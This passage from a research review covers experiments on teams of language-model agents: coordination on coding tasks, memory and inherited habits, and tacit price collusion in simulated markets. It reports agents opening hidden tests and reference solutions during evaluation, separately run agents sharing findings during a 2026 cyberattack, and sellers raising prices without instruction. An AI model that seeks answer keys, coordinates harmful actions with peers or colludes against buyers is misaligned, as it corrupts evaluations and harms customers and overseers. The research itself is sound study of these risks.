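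A coordinator made little difference to the success rate in the conflicting version of the shared-specification task, although a coordinator should help most when a team has to settle a disagreement. In this version, two agents had contradictory rules about whether a quantity of zero is valid. In the sealed runs, 69 of 91 teams without a coordinator succeeded, as did 69 of 93 with one. In one comparison from the earlier, unsealed runs, 20 of 20 teams without a coordinator had succeeded, against 6 of 10 with one, but this gap did not reappear. Success is only a rough measure of how well a team resolves the conflict, because the tests silently enforce one of the two rules and a team that agrees on the other fails.

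Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar result with much larger teams. Teams of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. One version of the prompt made one agent the CEO and told the others to take assignments from it. This instruction made little difference, and the games were bad with every version of the prompt.

Dividing the work in advance seems to help. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave each team of up to five agents twenty programming subtasks. The researchers assigned the subtasks beforehand in some runs and let the agents choose in others. Self-organised teams sent more messages, overwrote one another's files and had a median of 19 test failures along the way, compared with 4 for teams with fixed assignments. Self-organised teams typically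 worked at 0.88 times the speed of a single agent, while teams with fixed assignments worked at 1.36 times that speed. But agents with fixed assignments waited longer for the slowest member of their team.

### Files as a cheaper channel, but only sometimes

An agent that needs to tell seven others the same thing can write it once to a shared file, for them to read when needed, instead of sending seven messages. When Destefanis and Aste required teams to coordinate through files, eight-agent teams on the shared-specification task wrote about 42% fewer output tokens than teams that were free to choose how to coordinate (36% fewer in one session and 49% in the other). Four-agent teams saved about 25%. At list prices, the output of an eight-agent run cost roughly $2.50 instead of $4.30. The stored context that a model processes again at every turn also fell, from about 10.5 million tokens per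 run to 6.6 million.

On the chain task, the same rule increased output by about 17% with four agents and 10% with eight. On the sixteen-step chain, it raised sixteen agents' total from 333,000 to 578,000 tokens per run, and every run succeeded with or without it. The chain teams were already passing their work in files, so the rule only made them write and read more files.

The agents had adopted this habit even though the chain prompt asked them to coordinate through messages. On average, messaging came before file writing in only 12% to 14% of the chain runs. On the shared-specification task, messaging came first in 86% of the runs in which agents could choose. Most of those teams therefore relied on messaging, the more expensive channel, although they could have used files. Agents in fresh runs cannot correct this because no team knows what earlier teams spent.

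### An interface that no agent owned

The most consistent failure occurred on an eight-step chain that computes invoices. Teams of two and four agents succeeded in nine out of ten runs. All ten teams of eight failed at the same place.

Step 7 of the chain computes the tax, and step 8 formats the finished invoice. The specification requires step 7 to pass on the unrounded tax and step 8 to round every figure once. Suppose the tax is 10% on an amount of 33.333, or 3.3333. The total is 36.6663, which rounds to 36.67. If step 7 rounds the tax to 3.33 first, the total is 36.663, which rounds to 36.66. The program runs without an error, but the invoice total is one cent too low.

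In the smaller teams, one agent owned both steps and could make them fit together. In the teams of eight, the steps belonged to two agents, who each knew half of the rule. The transcripts show that all ten of these teams did discuss rounding, and they sent more messages than the four-agent teams. Destefanis and Aste conclude that every interface between agents needs an owner.

All twenty teams of sixteen succeeded on the longer chain with one step per agent, so splitting the work finely isn't enough to cause such a failure. The failure apparently also requires a rule that spans two steps and that neither of the agents doing them can check alone. A direct test of this explanation would keep eight agents but give steps 7 and 8 to the same one.

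*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of failure with other models and in real code repositories. The researchers wrote pairs of requests whose code had to work together through a shared interface. A single agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 completed both requests in 86% of cases. Two agents completed both in 57% of cases when they did not know of each other, and in 63% when they could exchange messages. In about half of the failures, the two pieces of code merged without conflict but disagreed on a name, on a function's inputs or outputs, or on the form of the data.

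Most of the messages were about the right things, but the agents left about a third of them unread and read fewer than a quarter before making their first edit. Mediratta and colleagues also studied pairs of requests that called for conflicting changes to the same piece of code. Runs in which the agents agreed on an owner for that code passed 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the others. Some of this gap may arise because agents agree on an owner more easily when the task is easier. Still, it supports the idea that teams need an owner for the interface more than another channel for discussing it.

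### The search for grading material

During the main collection, the agents could access material meant only for grading. They opened the hidden tests in 234 runs and the reference solution in 77. The prompts contained no instruction to do this and no rule against it, and the agents openly reported what they found. In 16 runs, an agent also read a finished solution from another run, so a few runs that were meant to start fresh were linked to others.

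Destefanis and Aste then repeated the most important configurations in a sealed environment, using teams of eight on the shared-specification task. They moved the real material out of the agents' reach and left marked placeholders in its place. At least one agent opened the placeholder for the hidden tests in 80% of the 244 sealed runs, and an agent opened a placeholder for another agent's instructions in 66%.

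The researchers interpret this as an unprompted search for the answer key. The agents may instead have just been exploring, since programmers who join a project normally look for its tests. The 80% figure also doesn't show that the behaviour is collective, because it counts teams in which at least one agent looked. If each of eight agents independently had an 18% chance of looking, at least one would look in about 80% of runs. To know whether being in a team makes the search more likely, one would need the rate for agents working alone.

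A passing grade means less if agents could have seen the tests, so Destefanis and Aste checked whether this access had produced their other results. Their main findings held when they excluded every affected run, and the saving from files was slightly larger in the unaffected runs, at 46% against 41%. In the sealed runs, agents again shifted from messages to files, and naming a coordinator again brought no benefit.

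### The same configuration in two sessions

Destefanis and Aste collected data on every configuration without a coordinator twice, in separate sessions with identical prompts. This gave them 27 pairs of matching configurations for each task, which they compared by the number of messages per run.

On the chain task, none of the 27 pairs differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons, and the averages typically changed by about 7%. On the shared-specification task, 13 of the 27 pairs differed significantly. In the most extreme case, the teams sent 31.4 messages per run in one session and 2.0 in the other. The effect of doubling a team on this task also varied, multiplying its messages by about 3.4 in one session and 5.4 in the other.

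According to the researchers, a chain largely determines who must talk to whom, while a team with a shared specification decides this for itself. The time between sessions doesn't explain the difference, because it was longer for the chain.

But freedom to organise cannot be the whole explanation. If both sessions had drawn their runs from the same distribution, runs would have varied as much within a session as between sessions, and few of the comparisons would have been significant. Something probably changed between the sessions and affected all the runs in each. Destefanis and Aste mention one possible cause, which is that fixing a model's version does not fix the state of the provider's systems. The freedom in the task may then have determined how strongly the teams reacted to the change. If so, even a large number of runs from one session can give a precise estimate that the next session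 contradicts. Similarly, in *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) found that an 18-point gap between two nearly identical set-ups of customer-service agents vanished in a second batch.

### Limits of the study

With ten runs per configuration, each success rate has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points, so comparisons that pool many configurations are much more reliable than the result for any single configuration. The researchers' rule called for more runs in 93 configurations whose results were too imprecise, but they decided not to do them. The network also omits file operations that agents performed by typing system commands instead of using the logged tools. The sealed runs cover only the shared-specification task, so the chain results, including the rounding failure, come from runs in which agents could reach the grading material.

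The results also come from one model, and teams using other models organise themselves differently. In Anthropic's game experiment, a team of 80 Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes to the shared code but merged few of them. Teams of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, two newer models, merged most of their changes, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Sonnet 5 agents also merged most of their changes, even though they worked on one another's files. Teams using a newer model may therefore not show the contacts and habits that Destefanis and Aste observed.

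Their tasks were also small. Two agents succeeded in every run of the basic shared-specification task, so additional agents had nothing to improve. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) gave self-organised teams six hours to rebuild large existing programs from scratch. On five very hard programs, the average share of tests passed rose from 19% with one agent to 29% with 128. On one of the five, it rose from 34% with one agent to 55% with 1,024, and agents in the 1,024-agent team also took on specialised roles. These gains show that large teams can be useful on large tasks, but they don't show how much of the benefit comes from interaction. The comparison is with a single agent, which does far less computation in six hours, not with the pooled work of many separate agents.

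## What carries over from one run to the next?

In linked runs, a team can learn from the resources earlier runs used or the results they achieved, but it can also pick up habits that don't help it. Stored memory, shared files, inherited instructions and trained weights can all carry such habits. In each case, the team saves some output from one run, then retrieves and copies it in a later run, producing more output of the same kind.

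### The Pólya urn

George Pólya's urn model shows what this loop can do even when no method is better than another. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random and returns it with a new ball of the same colour.

Suppose the team that builds the expense program has two equally good methods. In method R, one agent joins the parts at the end, and in method B, the agents merge their work as they go. The folder starts with one note about each method. Before each run, the team picks a note at random and uses the method it describes. After the run, the team adds another note about that method.

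The team has an even chance of using R in the first run. If it does, two of the three notes describe R, so the chance of R in the second run is 2/3. After a second R, the chance of R in the third run is 3/4. The chance of three R's in a row is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. Exactly two R's can occur in three orders, each with a probability of 1/12, which adds up to 1/4. Exactly one R and no R's also have a probability of 1/4 each.

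The same pattern holds for any number of runs. After n runs, every sequence with k uses of R has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, whatever the order. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences, so the chance of exactly k uses is 1/(n + 1), and all counts from 0 to n are equally likely. In any single chain of runs, R's share approaches a fixed value, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

The table compares this with a team that tosses a coin before each of 100 fresh runs.

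| R's share of 100 runs | Fresh runs | Linked runs |
|---|---|---|
| Between 40% and 60% | 96% | 21% |
| At most 10% or at least 90% | practically 0% | 22% |

Two identical teams can thus develop very different habits, and a developer who watches only one may mistake a chance result for a preference. Chance has most of its effect in the early runs. If a team uses R in each of its first three runs, the probability that B will have the larger share in the long run is only 1/16, or about 6%.

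Small changes to the rule have large effects. If the team always uses the method with the most notes, every later run repeats the method used in the first. If the team tosses a coin instead of following the notes in a tenth of its runs, its share of R will eventually return to 50%, but very slowly. A team with nine of twelve notes in favour of R after ten runs can still expect a share of about 66% after a thousand. If the team keeps notes only about successful runs, the method that succeeds more often will eventually take over.

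### Stored memory

An agent with memory saves a record of each task and what it did. When a new task arrives, software finds the most similar earlier tasks and puts their records into the prompt as examples. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that the more closely a new task resembles the earlier one, the more closely the agent's output resembles the earlier output. The agent copies mistakes as well as good solutions, and if it saves a copied mistake, the memory then contains that mistake twice.

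The researchers tested this on three agents that worked alone, mostly using GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about health records, one planned a car's path and one classified attacks on a network. Each started with a small set of examples and worked through between 1,200 and about 2,400 tasks.

| What the agent added to its memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
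| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that an automatic check approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks that the agent had done correctly | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

On two of the three tasks, agents that remembered everything did clearly worse than agents that learned nothing, and on the third they did no better. Strict selection worked best, as we would expect from the urn with notes only about successes. But Xiong and colleagues made the strict selection by comparing each result with the known correct answer, which a working team usually doesn't have.

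Many agents also store general rules they have inferred from their records, and these can be hard to remove. In the expense example, suppose a developer deletes the outdated rule about checking dates from the notes but leaves the programs that the team wrote while following it. An agent that reads those programs to learn what works may infer the same rule and write it back into the notes. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this loop error reproduction.

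One study tested single agents, using three different models, on simulated household chores, online shopping and science experiments. After ten rounds of practice, agents that had kept only records of what they did succeeded on 53.5% of new tasks, compared with 49.0% for agents that had kept only rules and 49.3% for agents that had kept both. Agents did best, at 59.9%, when they kept the records, worked out guidance from them when a task called for it, and then threw the guidance away.

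That design also learned when to use guidance and what kind to use, which could explain part of its lead. In a more direct comparison, Wang and colleagues changed only whether the agent discarded its guidance or stored it. Discarding it was better in all four settings, by 3 to 28 percentage points. Adding rules to the best design lowered its success rate in that test from 56% to 44%, even though another model had vetted the rules.

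The evidence that errors reproduce is weaker. In most of the six settings studied, rules derived from work done under a bad rule were more often bad. But a rule counted as bad if the agent succeeded less often on tasks for which it had retrieved that rule, so a sound rule retrieved mainly for hard tasks could also count as bad. A better test would plant a wrong rule in randomly chosen chains, delete it after a few runs and count how often it returns.

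### Memory drift and agent drift

Stored knowledge can also change when an agent repeatedly summarises it. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, define memory drift as a gradual departure of stored knowledge from the truth. In their example, a user likes mild spicy food. One summary shortens this to "likes spicy food", a later one changes it to "loves very spicy food", and the agent then suggests ghost pepper wings. Drift can also be procedural, as when an agent finds a convoluted way to do something simple, saves it and stops looking for a better one. This resembles the urn, because repeated use strengthens the habit. The spicy-food example differs from the urn because each summary pushes the memory further in the same direction and nothing makes it settle.

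Lam and colleagues also derive a limit on drift. If each rewriting of an agent's memory adds an error of at most ε, then T rewritings add at most Tε. If the agent corrects its memory against the original records after every N rewritings, the error stays below about Nε, plus whatever the correction misses. With ε = 0.01, fifty rewritings could add an error of up to 0.5, but only about 0.05 with a correction after every five. Real errors may partly cancel out, and the paper doesn't measure how fast memories drift.

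*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) applies the idea to whole teams. It distinguishes semantic drift, where the output moves away from the original purpose, from coordination drift, where agreement between agents breaks down, and behavioural drift, where agents take up new strategies. To detect all three, Rath proposes a stability index that combines twelve measures, including how similar answers are over time, which tools agents choose and how many times humans intervene. The index uses the first 20 interactions as a baseline.

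According to Rath, drift becomes detectable after a median of 73 interactions and is associated with a fall in task success from 87.3% to 50.6%. These figures are projections from 847 simulated workflows, whereas Xiong, Wang and their colleagues measured agents that attempted the tasks. Rath's figures are therefore not evidence of how often deployed teams drift or how much it harms them. The index would also have to be paired with a separate measure of quality, because a team also moves away from its first 20 interactions when it finds a better way to divide its work.

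### Shared files

A shared file can influence other agents long after the agent that wrote it has stopped running. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated world designed around this effect. Agents with limited lifespans move on a grid, gather energy, exchange messages and reproduce. They can also write texts that remain on the grid after they die, and later agents can read and alter these texts. An agent's lifetime corresponds to a run in other experiments.

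Some texts branched into families of versions. The agents also divided labour and tried to set up forms of government. Outcomes differed between simulations, and the researchers traced the differences to specific innovations and forms of organisation. But they used a language model to interpret the logs, so labels such as "governance attempt" depend partly on how that model interpreted the agents' writing.

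*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) observed six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks. The underlying models remember nothing between sessions, but at the start of each session an agent reads files in which it has described its identity and its policy for acting. It can rewrite these files for its next session. One agent addressed its file "To the next self who wakes up". The agents also shared some of what they learned. When one exposed a fraudulent marketplace for odd jobs, the others received the warning and did not have to discover the fraud themselves.

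To test whether the agents became more distinct, the researchers measured how well the content of their texts separated them into six groups. In work the agents started on their own initiative, this separation rose from near zero in early April to a peak in mid-May, then stayed well above its starting level. In group conversation, it remained near zero.

One would expect this if each agent built on its own earlier writing, but the agents already differed at the start because they ran on four different kinds of model. Masumori and colleagues also changed the system several times along the way. A stronger test would start several copies of one model with the same files and keep the system fixed.

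Files can also link runs that a developer meant to keep separate. In the Destefanis and Aste study, some of the coding agents read finished solutions from other runs. In a more serious incident in 2026, many separately run OpenAI agents shared findings through an unintended channel during a cyberattack on another company, and some cited their peers' actions as a reason to continue. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson concludes that such failures can be highly correlated, so when one instance of a model fails in a certain situation, others are likely to fail too.

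### Strategies that later agents inherit

The loop is easier to study when an experimenter decides what each generation of agents receives from the one before. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) did this in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, where twelve copies of one model play a donor game. In each of twelve rounds, half of the agents act as donors. A donor gives up some of its units, and its partner receives twice that amount. The roles then switch, and no two agents meet more than once.

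Each agent starts with 10 units. The average stays at 10 if nobody gives anything and reaches 30,720 if everybody always gives everything. But a single agent does best by keeping its units, unless the others give less to agents that have been stingy. So that agents can do this, the donor sees how much its partner gave in the previous round, how much the recipient of that gift had given before, and so on for up to three steps.

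After each game, the six richest agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, and then each writes a one-sentence strategy. Vallinder and Hughes ran this process for ten generations, five separate times for each model.

Cooperation rose on average among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, fell slightly in all five chains of GPT-4o agents, and rose and then collapsed in several chains of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents. These models date from 2024, so the ranking is now mainly of historical interest, but the differences between chains of the same model are still instructive. Cooperation took hold in only three of the five Claude chains. The first generation in those three gave away an average of 50%, 53% and 54% of its units, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two.

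Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population ends in mutual defection unless it starts with a minimum level of generosity. The evidence is thin, with only five chains. Even if initial generosity made no difference, the three successful chains would be the three that started out most generous one time in ten by chance.

Vallinder and Hughes also could not tell whether the changes arose because generous agents survived more often or because the model tended to write more generous strategies whenever it revised old ones. In the best Claude chain, new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, which points to the second explanation.

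*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, solve an arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers in each of 25 rounds. The agents differ only in their standing instructions. Every answer earns 100 units. In one market, a wrong answer costs 500 units, and in another, each token the agent writes costs one unit. When an agent goes bankrupt, a language model rewrites a copy of the instructions of one of the five most profitable agents, and a new agent starts with the rewritten version. In a neutral version, the researchers remove two agents at random each round and copy randomly chosen ones.

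The agents have no memory and never learn how the market pays. In the market that charges for tokens, an agent starts with 1,000 units. If it writes 309 tokens per round, the average in the first round, it loses 209 units each time and is bankrupt after five rounds. Agents whose instructions keep them brief last longer, so their instructions spread. The table shows averages over ten repetitions of each version.

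| Version | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the market that charged for tokens, even though that market did not reward wrong answers. This happened because the model needs to write out its working to get such problems right, and the surviving instructions banned it. One of them contained the sentence "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten repetitions, all the final agents descended from a single founder.

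Such a control is necessary because accuracy rose by 29 points in the neutral version, which had no selection. That is about half the rise in the market that punished errors. The increase was not statistically significant with ten repetitions, but Pilgrim and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting alone may favour more elaborate instructions. Selection clearly explains the collapse in accuracy, since the collapse ran against that tendency.

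Larger groups can change which strategies spread by imitation. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who each choose a model and tell it to write either a selfish or a public-spirited strategy. After some games, users compare their earnings with those of a random peer and tend to copy the peer's choice if it earned more. With groups of 64 players, the populations ended up mostly selfish and earned little overall.

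One of the games shows why group size matters. Each player either keeps one unit or contributes it to a pot, which is doubled and split equally among all players. A contributor gets back half a unit from its own contribution in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64, so it loses almost twice as much by contributing in the larger group. Players who copy the best earners never see how much the group as a whole has lost.

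Inheritance can also speed up learning. In *Language and Experience* (2025), learners passed messages about ten computer games down ten generations. Performance rose in every game the first generation had not already mastered. But one game had two good survival strategies, and a message could describe only one of them. This sometimes steered later generations away from the other strategy, and their performance occasionally dropped. As in the urn, what the early learners happened to try limited what later ones considered.

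### Trained weights

Training can store the results of earlier runs in the model's weights. After an agent acts and receives a reward, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. The agent keeps these tendencies in the next run without having to retrieve anything.

The classic example is OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment, whose agents were neural networks that did not use language. The hiders scored when no seeker could see any of them, and the seekers scored when they could see a hider. The simulated rooms contained boxes and ramps, but neither team received a reward for using them. Only the networks' weights carried over from one game to the next.

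Over hundreds of millions of games, the two teams developed a series of strategies to counter each other. At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. The hiders then learned to barricade themselves in with boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls. The hiders responded by locking the ramps in place before the seekers could move. Later the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter, and the hiders then learned to lock the boxes too. Each new habit changed the problem the other team had to solve, so the sequence continued even though the rules stayed the same.

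Developers of language-model agents can combine training with the other carriers. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, describes systems that first collect experience as text and then periodically compress it into the model's weights. This saves the agent from searching a growing memory. But it makes a bad habit harder to remove, because a developer can't delete it from the weights as they could delete a line from a text file. The habit also reaches every agent that runs on the new model, including those that had no part in the original runs. Training data may also carry habits over less directly. Anderson expects accounts of the OpenAI incident to appear in the data for future models, which could slightly strengthen their tendency to form such groups.

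Trained agents can also end up with different habits even when they start out the same. Anagnou and Salge cite a 2020 experiment in which algorithms learned to set prices in a simulated market. Across 1,000 repetitions with identical parameters, the final prices varied, and how the algorithms came to coordinate depended on the history of their interactions.

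## Why do agents in repeated markets raise prices without being told to?

Two shops that sell similar goods would both earn more if both charged more. But each can usually gain by charging a little less than the other, which keeps prices down. When the same two shops compete every day and see each other's prices, a cut today may provoke the rival to cut tomorrow, so both may do better by leaving prices high. This is called tacit collusion when prices stay above the competitive level without any agreement between the sellers. In several experiments, language-model agents told only to pursue profit have reached such prices.

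### Price competition in a single round

Most of these experiments use the same simulated market. Each seller offers one product of quality 2 that costs 1 to make, and all sellers set their prices at the same time. Buyers can also buy nothing, which has a value of 0. If seller A charges a and seller B charges b, A wins this share of the potential buyers:

e^((2 − a)/0.25) ÷ [e^((2 − a)/0.25) + e^((2 − b)/0.25) + 1]

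Here e is about 2.718, and the 1 accounts for people who buy nothing. The 0.25 sets how sensitive buyers are to price. At this value, a seller that charges 0.10 less than its rival sells about 1.5 times as much. The rival keeps some customers because the products differ and some buyers prefer the more expensive one. A's profit per potential buyer is its share multiplied by its margin, a − 1.

The Nash price is the price at which neither seller can gain by changing its own price alone. In this market it is about 1.473, and each seller earns 0.223. If A alone cut its price to 1.37, it would earn 0.212, and if it raised its price to 1.57, it would earn 0.215. The joint-profit price, about 1.925, gives the two sellers the highest combined profit, so a single owner of both shops would choose it.

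| A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 (Nash) | 1.47 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| 1.55 | 1.55 | 0.254 | 0.254 |
| 1.70 | 1.70 | 0.304 | 0.304 |
| 1.55 | 1.70 | 0.321 | 0.224 |
| 1.92 (joint profit) | 1.92 | 0.337 | 0.337 |

### Why repetition lets restraint pay

Suppose both sellers charge 1.70 and each earn 0.304 per round. If A cuts its price to 1.55, it earns 0.321 in that round, a gain of 0.017. If B never reacted, A would keep this gain in every round. But if B matches the cut in the next round and both then return to 1.70, A earns 0.321 + 0.254 = 0.575 over the two rounds, compared with 0.608 if it had stayed at 1.70. If both sellers instead drop to the Nash price for good, A earns 0.081 less in every later round than it would have at 1.70, a loss nearly five times its one-round gain.

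Whether the cut is worthwhile therefore depends on how much a seller cares about the future. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, derive a condition for a similar market. Let δ be the weight that a seller gives to the next round's profit compared with this round's. If any cut leads permanently to the Nash price, restraint pays when

δ ≥ (profit from cutting − profit from restraint) ÷ (profit from cutting − Nash profit).

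In the example, the required weight is 0.017/0.098, or about 0.17, so even a fairly impatient seller should hold its price at 1.70. At the joint-profit price, the best cut is to about 1.66 and earns 0.412, so the required weight rises to about 0.4. Sellers must be more patient to hold a higher price because they gain more by undercutting it.

Sellers also have reason to keep prices high only if they don't know which round is the last. If they know, both should cut prices in that round, because no later round remains in which to punish them. Since both will cut in the last round anyway, keeping prices high in the round before earns no reward either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Experimenters therefore usually don't tell the agents how long the game will last.

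This theory explains how high prices can last once sellers reach them. But many different prices can last this way, and so can the Nash price. The theory doesn't explain how sellers that cannot talk to each other would reach a high price.

### The collusion score

Researchers usually measure the outcome with a score based on profit:

collusion score = (actual profit − Nash profit) ÷ (joint-profit maximum − Nash profit)

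The score is 0 when sellers earn what they would at the Nash price and 1 when they earn the most they jointly could. At a common price of 1.70, it is (0.304 − 0.223)/(0.337 − 0.223), or about 0.71.

A low score doesn't always mean low prices, so the score is informative only alongside the price. If both sellers charged 2.50, far more than the joint-profit price, most people would buy nothing and each seller would earn only 0.160. The score would then be about −0.55, as low as in a fierce price war.

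### From trained algorithms to language models

Emilio Calvano and colleagues used this market in 2020 to study Q-learning, an older kind of learning algorithm. A Q-learning seller keeps a table with an estimated long-run value for each price it might charge, given the prices in the previous round. After each round it updates the table using its profit. Pairs of these sellers started with no knowledge of the market and ended up charging well above the Nash price. They also learned to answer a price cut with low prices of their own and then return gradually to the high price.

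Some economists doubted that this would matter in practice, because Q-learning needs long and costly training and competitors can exploit the trained algorithms. Keppo and colleagues, for instance, trained Q-learning sellers until each seller's preferred prices had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds in a row. Language models don't need this training because their developers have already trained them on text, so a firm can use them straight away.

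Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, used a GPT-4 agent to set each seller's price. In each round, an agent received up to 100 rounds of prices along with its own sales and profits, plus the notes on plans and insights it had written in the previous round. The prompt did not include the demand formula or reveal that the rival was a computer program. It gave long-run profit as the top priority and did not mention collusion, retaliation or price wars.

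The researchers compared two versions of the prompt, with 21 runs of 300 rounds each. One version repeated that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability. The other encouraged riskier experiments and added that pricing below the competitor typically leads to more sales. Prices ended above the Nash level with both versions. With the profit-focused version, they were clearly higher, sometimes above the price that maximises joint profit, and profits came close to the joint maximum.

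The added fact about lower prices doesn't explain the difference, because agents with the profit-focused prompt consistently said yes when asked whether a lower price would sell more. The prompt apparently changed what the agents paid attention to rather than what they knew. A shop owner could easily choose either wording without expecting it to affect prices. Fish and colleagues have since found similar results with GPT-5.2, so the effect isn't limited to models from 2023.

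### What keeps the prices up?

Agents may raise prices to avoid a price war. Fish and colleagues split the agents' plans into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned price wars, 221 of which were about avoiding one. Agents with the profit-focused prompt wrote about 60% of these.

The researchers tested whether such sentences affect prices by returning to early rounds of finished runs. They replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, deleted its insights and let it choose a price again. Across 3,024 tests, prices were on average 0.039 higher than in the original runs, or about 9% of the distance between the Nash price and the joint-profit price. Sentences about undercutting the rival lowered prices by an average of 0.038 across 4,032 tests.

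The content of the sentences must have affected prices, because prices moved in opposite directions in the two sets of tests. The researchers deleted the insights in both, so deletion alone can't explain the difference. The tests cover only the next price, so they don't show how much of the high price at the end of a run comes from fear of a price war.

The theory also requires sellers to retaliate, and the evidence for this is weaker. In the runs with the profit-focused prompt, a seller lowered its price by only about 0.01 on average after its rival had cut by 0.10. It also carried over about half of its own previous price change. Fish and colleagues regard this as consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments, but the punishment is very mild. If A cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66 and left it there, these estimates imply that B would eventually lower its price only to about 1.87. A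 would then earn about 0.39 per round, up from 0.337. A large cut might provoke a stronger response than the average, but the measured responses alone would not make undercutting unprofitable.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, provides more direct evidence that high prices can last without much retaliation. The experiment had four sellers in each market and used the cheapest current models from four companies (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash). Each configuration had 20 runs of 200 rounds. With four sellers, the Nash price is 1.33 and the joint-profit price is 2.05. The table shows markets in which all four sellers used the same model.

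| Model | Average price | Collusion score | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 of 20 |
| GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 of 20 |

In the first 30 rounds, Claude and Gemini sellers responded to about half of new undercuts by cutting their own prices. After that they mostly stopped changing their prices and responded to only about one in five. Some rivals profited from this. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, the DeepSeek sellers charged about six cents less on average and scored 0.87, against 0.59 for the Gemini sellers. The Gemini sellers could have ended this advantage by matching the lower price, but they usually didn't.

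Early retaliation may have discouraged further price cuts, as the theory requires. Later, inertia seems to have been much of the reason prices stayed high. Economists have had a similar dispute about Q-learning sellers, whose prices may stay high partly because the algorithms stop exploring too soon.

Inertia also makes the starting price important. Before seeing any market data, every Gemini seller in every run charged 3.00 and every Claude seller charged 2.50. Both prices are far above the joint-profit level, and neither can result from interaction because the sellers had not yet interacted. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the price stayed at 3.00, where each seller earned less than half what it would have earned at the Nash price. In most other runs, prices fell during the first rounds and then stopped falling.

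The stable common price depends on how the sellers react to one another, but it may be high partly because a single agent already tends to price high. Only the effect of the sellers' reactions can be called emergent. An experimenter who looks only at the last fifty rounds can't separate these two causes. A useful check is to ask lone agents for an opening price and compare it with the price on which the market settles.

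Keppo and colleagues provide evidence that high prices depend on whether agents value future profit, and aren't just a fixed habit. When they gave a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model the demand formula and asked it to price for a single round, it came within 5% of the Nash price in 88 of 100 cases. In repeated markets without the formula, pairs of agents using the same model settled at a competitive price of about 1.47 when told to care only about the current round. Pairs told to weight future profit at δ = 0.95 settled at about 1.80.

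None of this shows where the agents learned to avoid price wars. Fish and colleagues think models may have learned it from academic papers and court documents about collusion, in which case the agents would partly be recalling what was in their training data. They note that this could create a feedback loop, in which more published cases about price-setting algorithms lead later models to collude more.

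### More sellers and different sellers

Economists expect collusion to become harder as the number of sellers grows, because each seller gets a smaller share of the joint profit and can take customers from more rivals by undercutting them. Keppo and colleagues tested this with two to five patient agents, running each group size ten times for up to 1,000 rounds. They counted a market as settled once all prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds.

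The reported prices were 22%, 36%, 11% and 3% above the competitive level. These percentages all use the two-seller Nash price of 1.47 as that level, even though the Nash price falls as sellers are added. The last column of the table compares each result with the Nash price for the actual number of sellers.

| Sellers | Price reached | Rounds until settled | Correct Nash price | Rise over 1.47 | Rise over correct Nash price |
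|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 195 | 1.47 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 208 | 1.37 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 542 | 1.33 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | never | 1.31 | 3% | 15% |

With the correct benchmark, four sellers raised prices about as much as two did, although they took much longer to settle. Five sellers never settled, but even their lowest final-round price averaged 15% above the Nash level. The experiment supports the idea that more sellers make collusion slower and less stable, but it doesn't show that five sellers are enough to restore competition. The peak at three sellers is odd. Their price, 2.00, is exactly the joint-profit price for three sellers, but it is also a round number that agents could easily converge on for other reasons.

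Keppo and colleagues then paired agents that differed in some way.

| Pair of sellers | Price reached | Rise over Nash price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% |
| Patient agents with 32 and 14 billion parameters | 1.78 | 21% |
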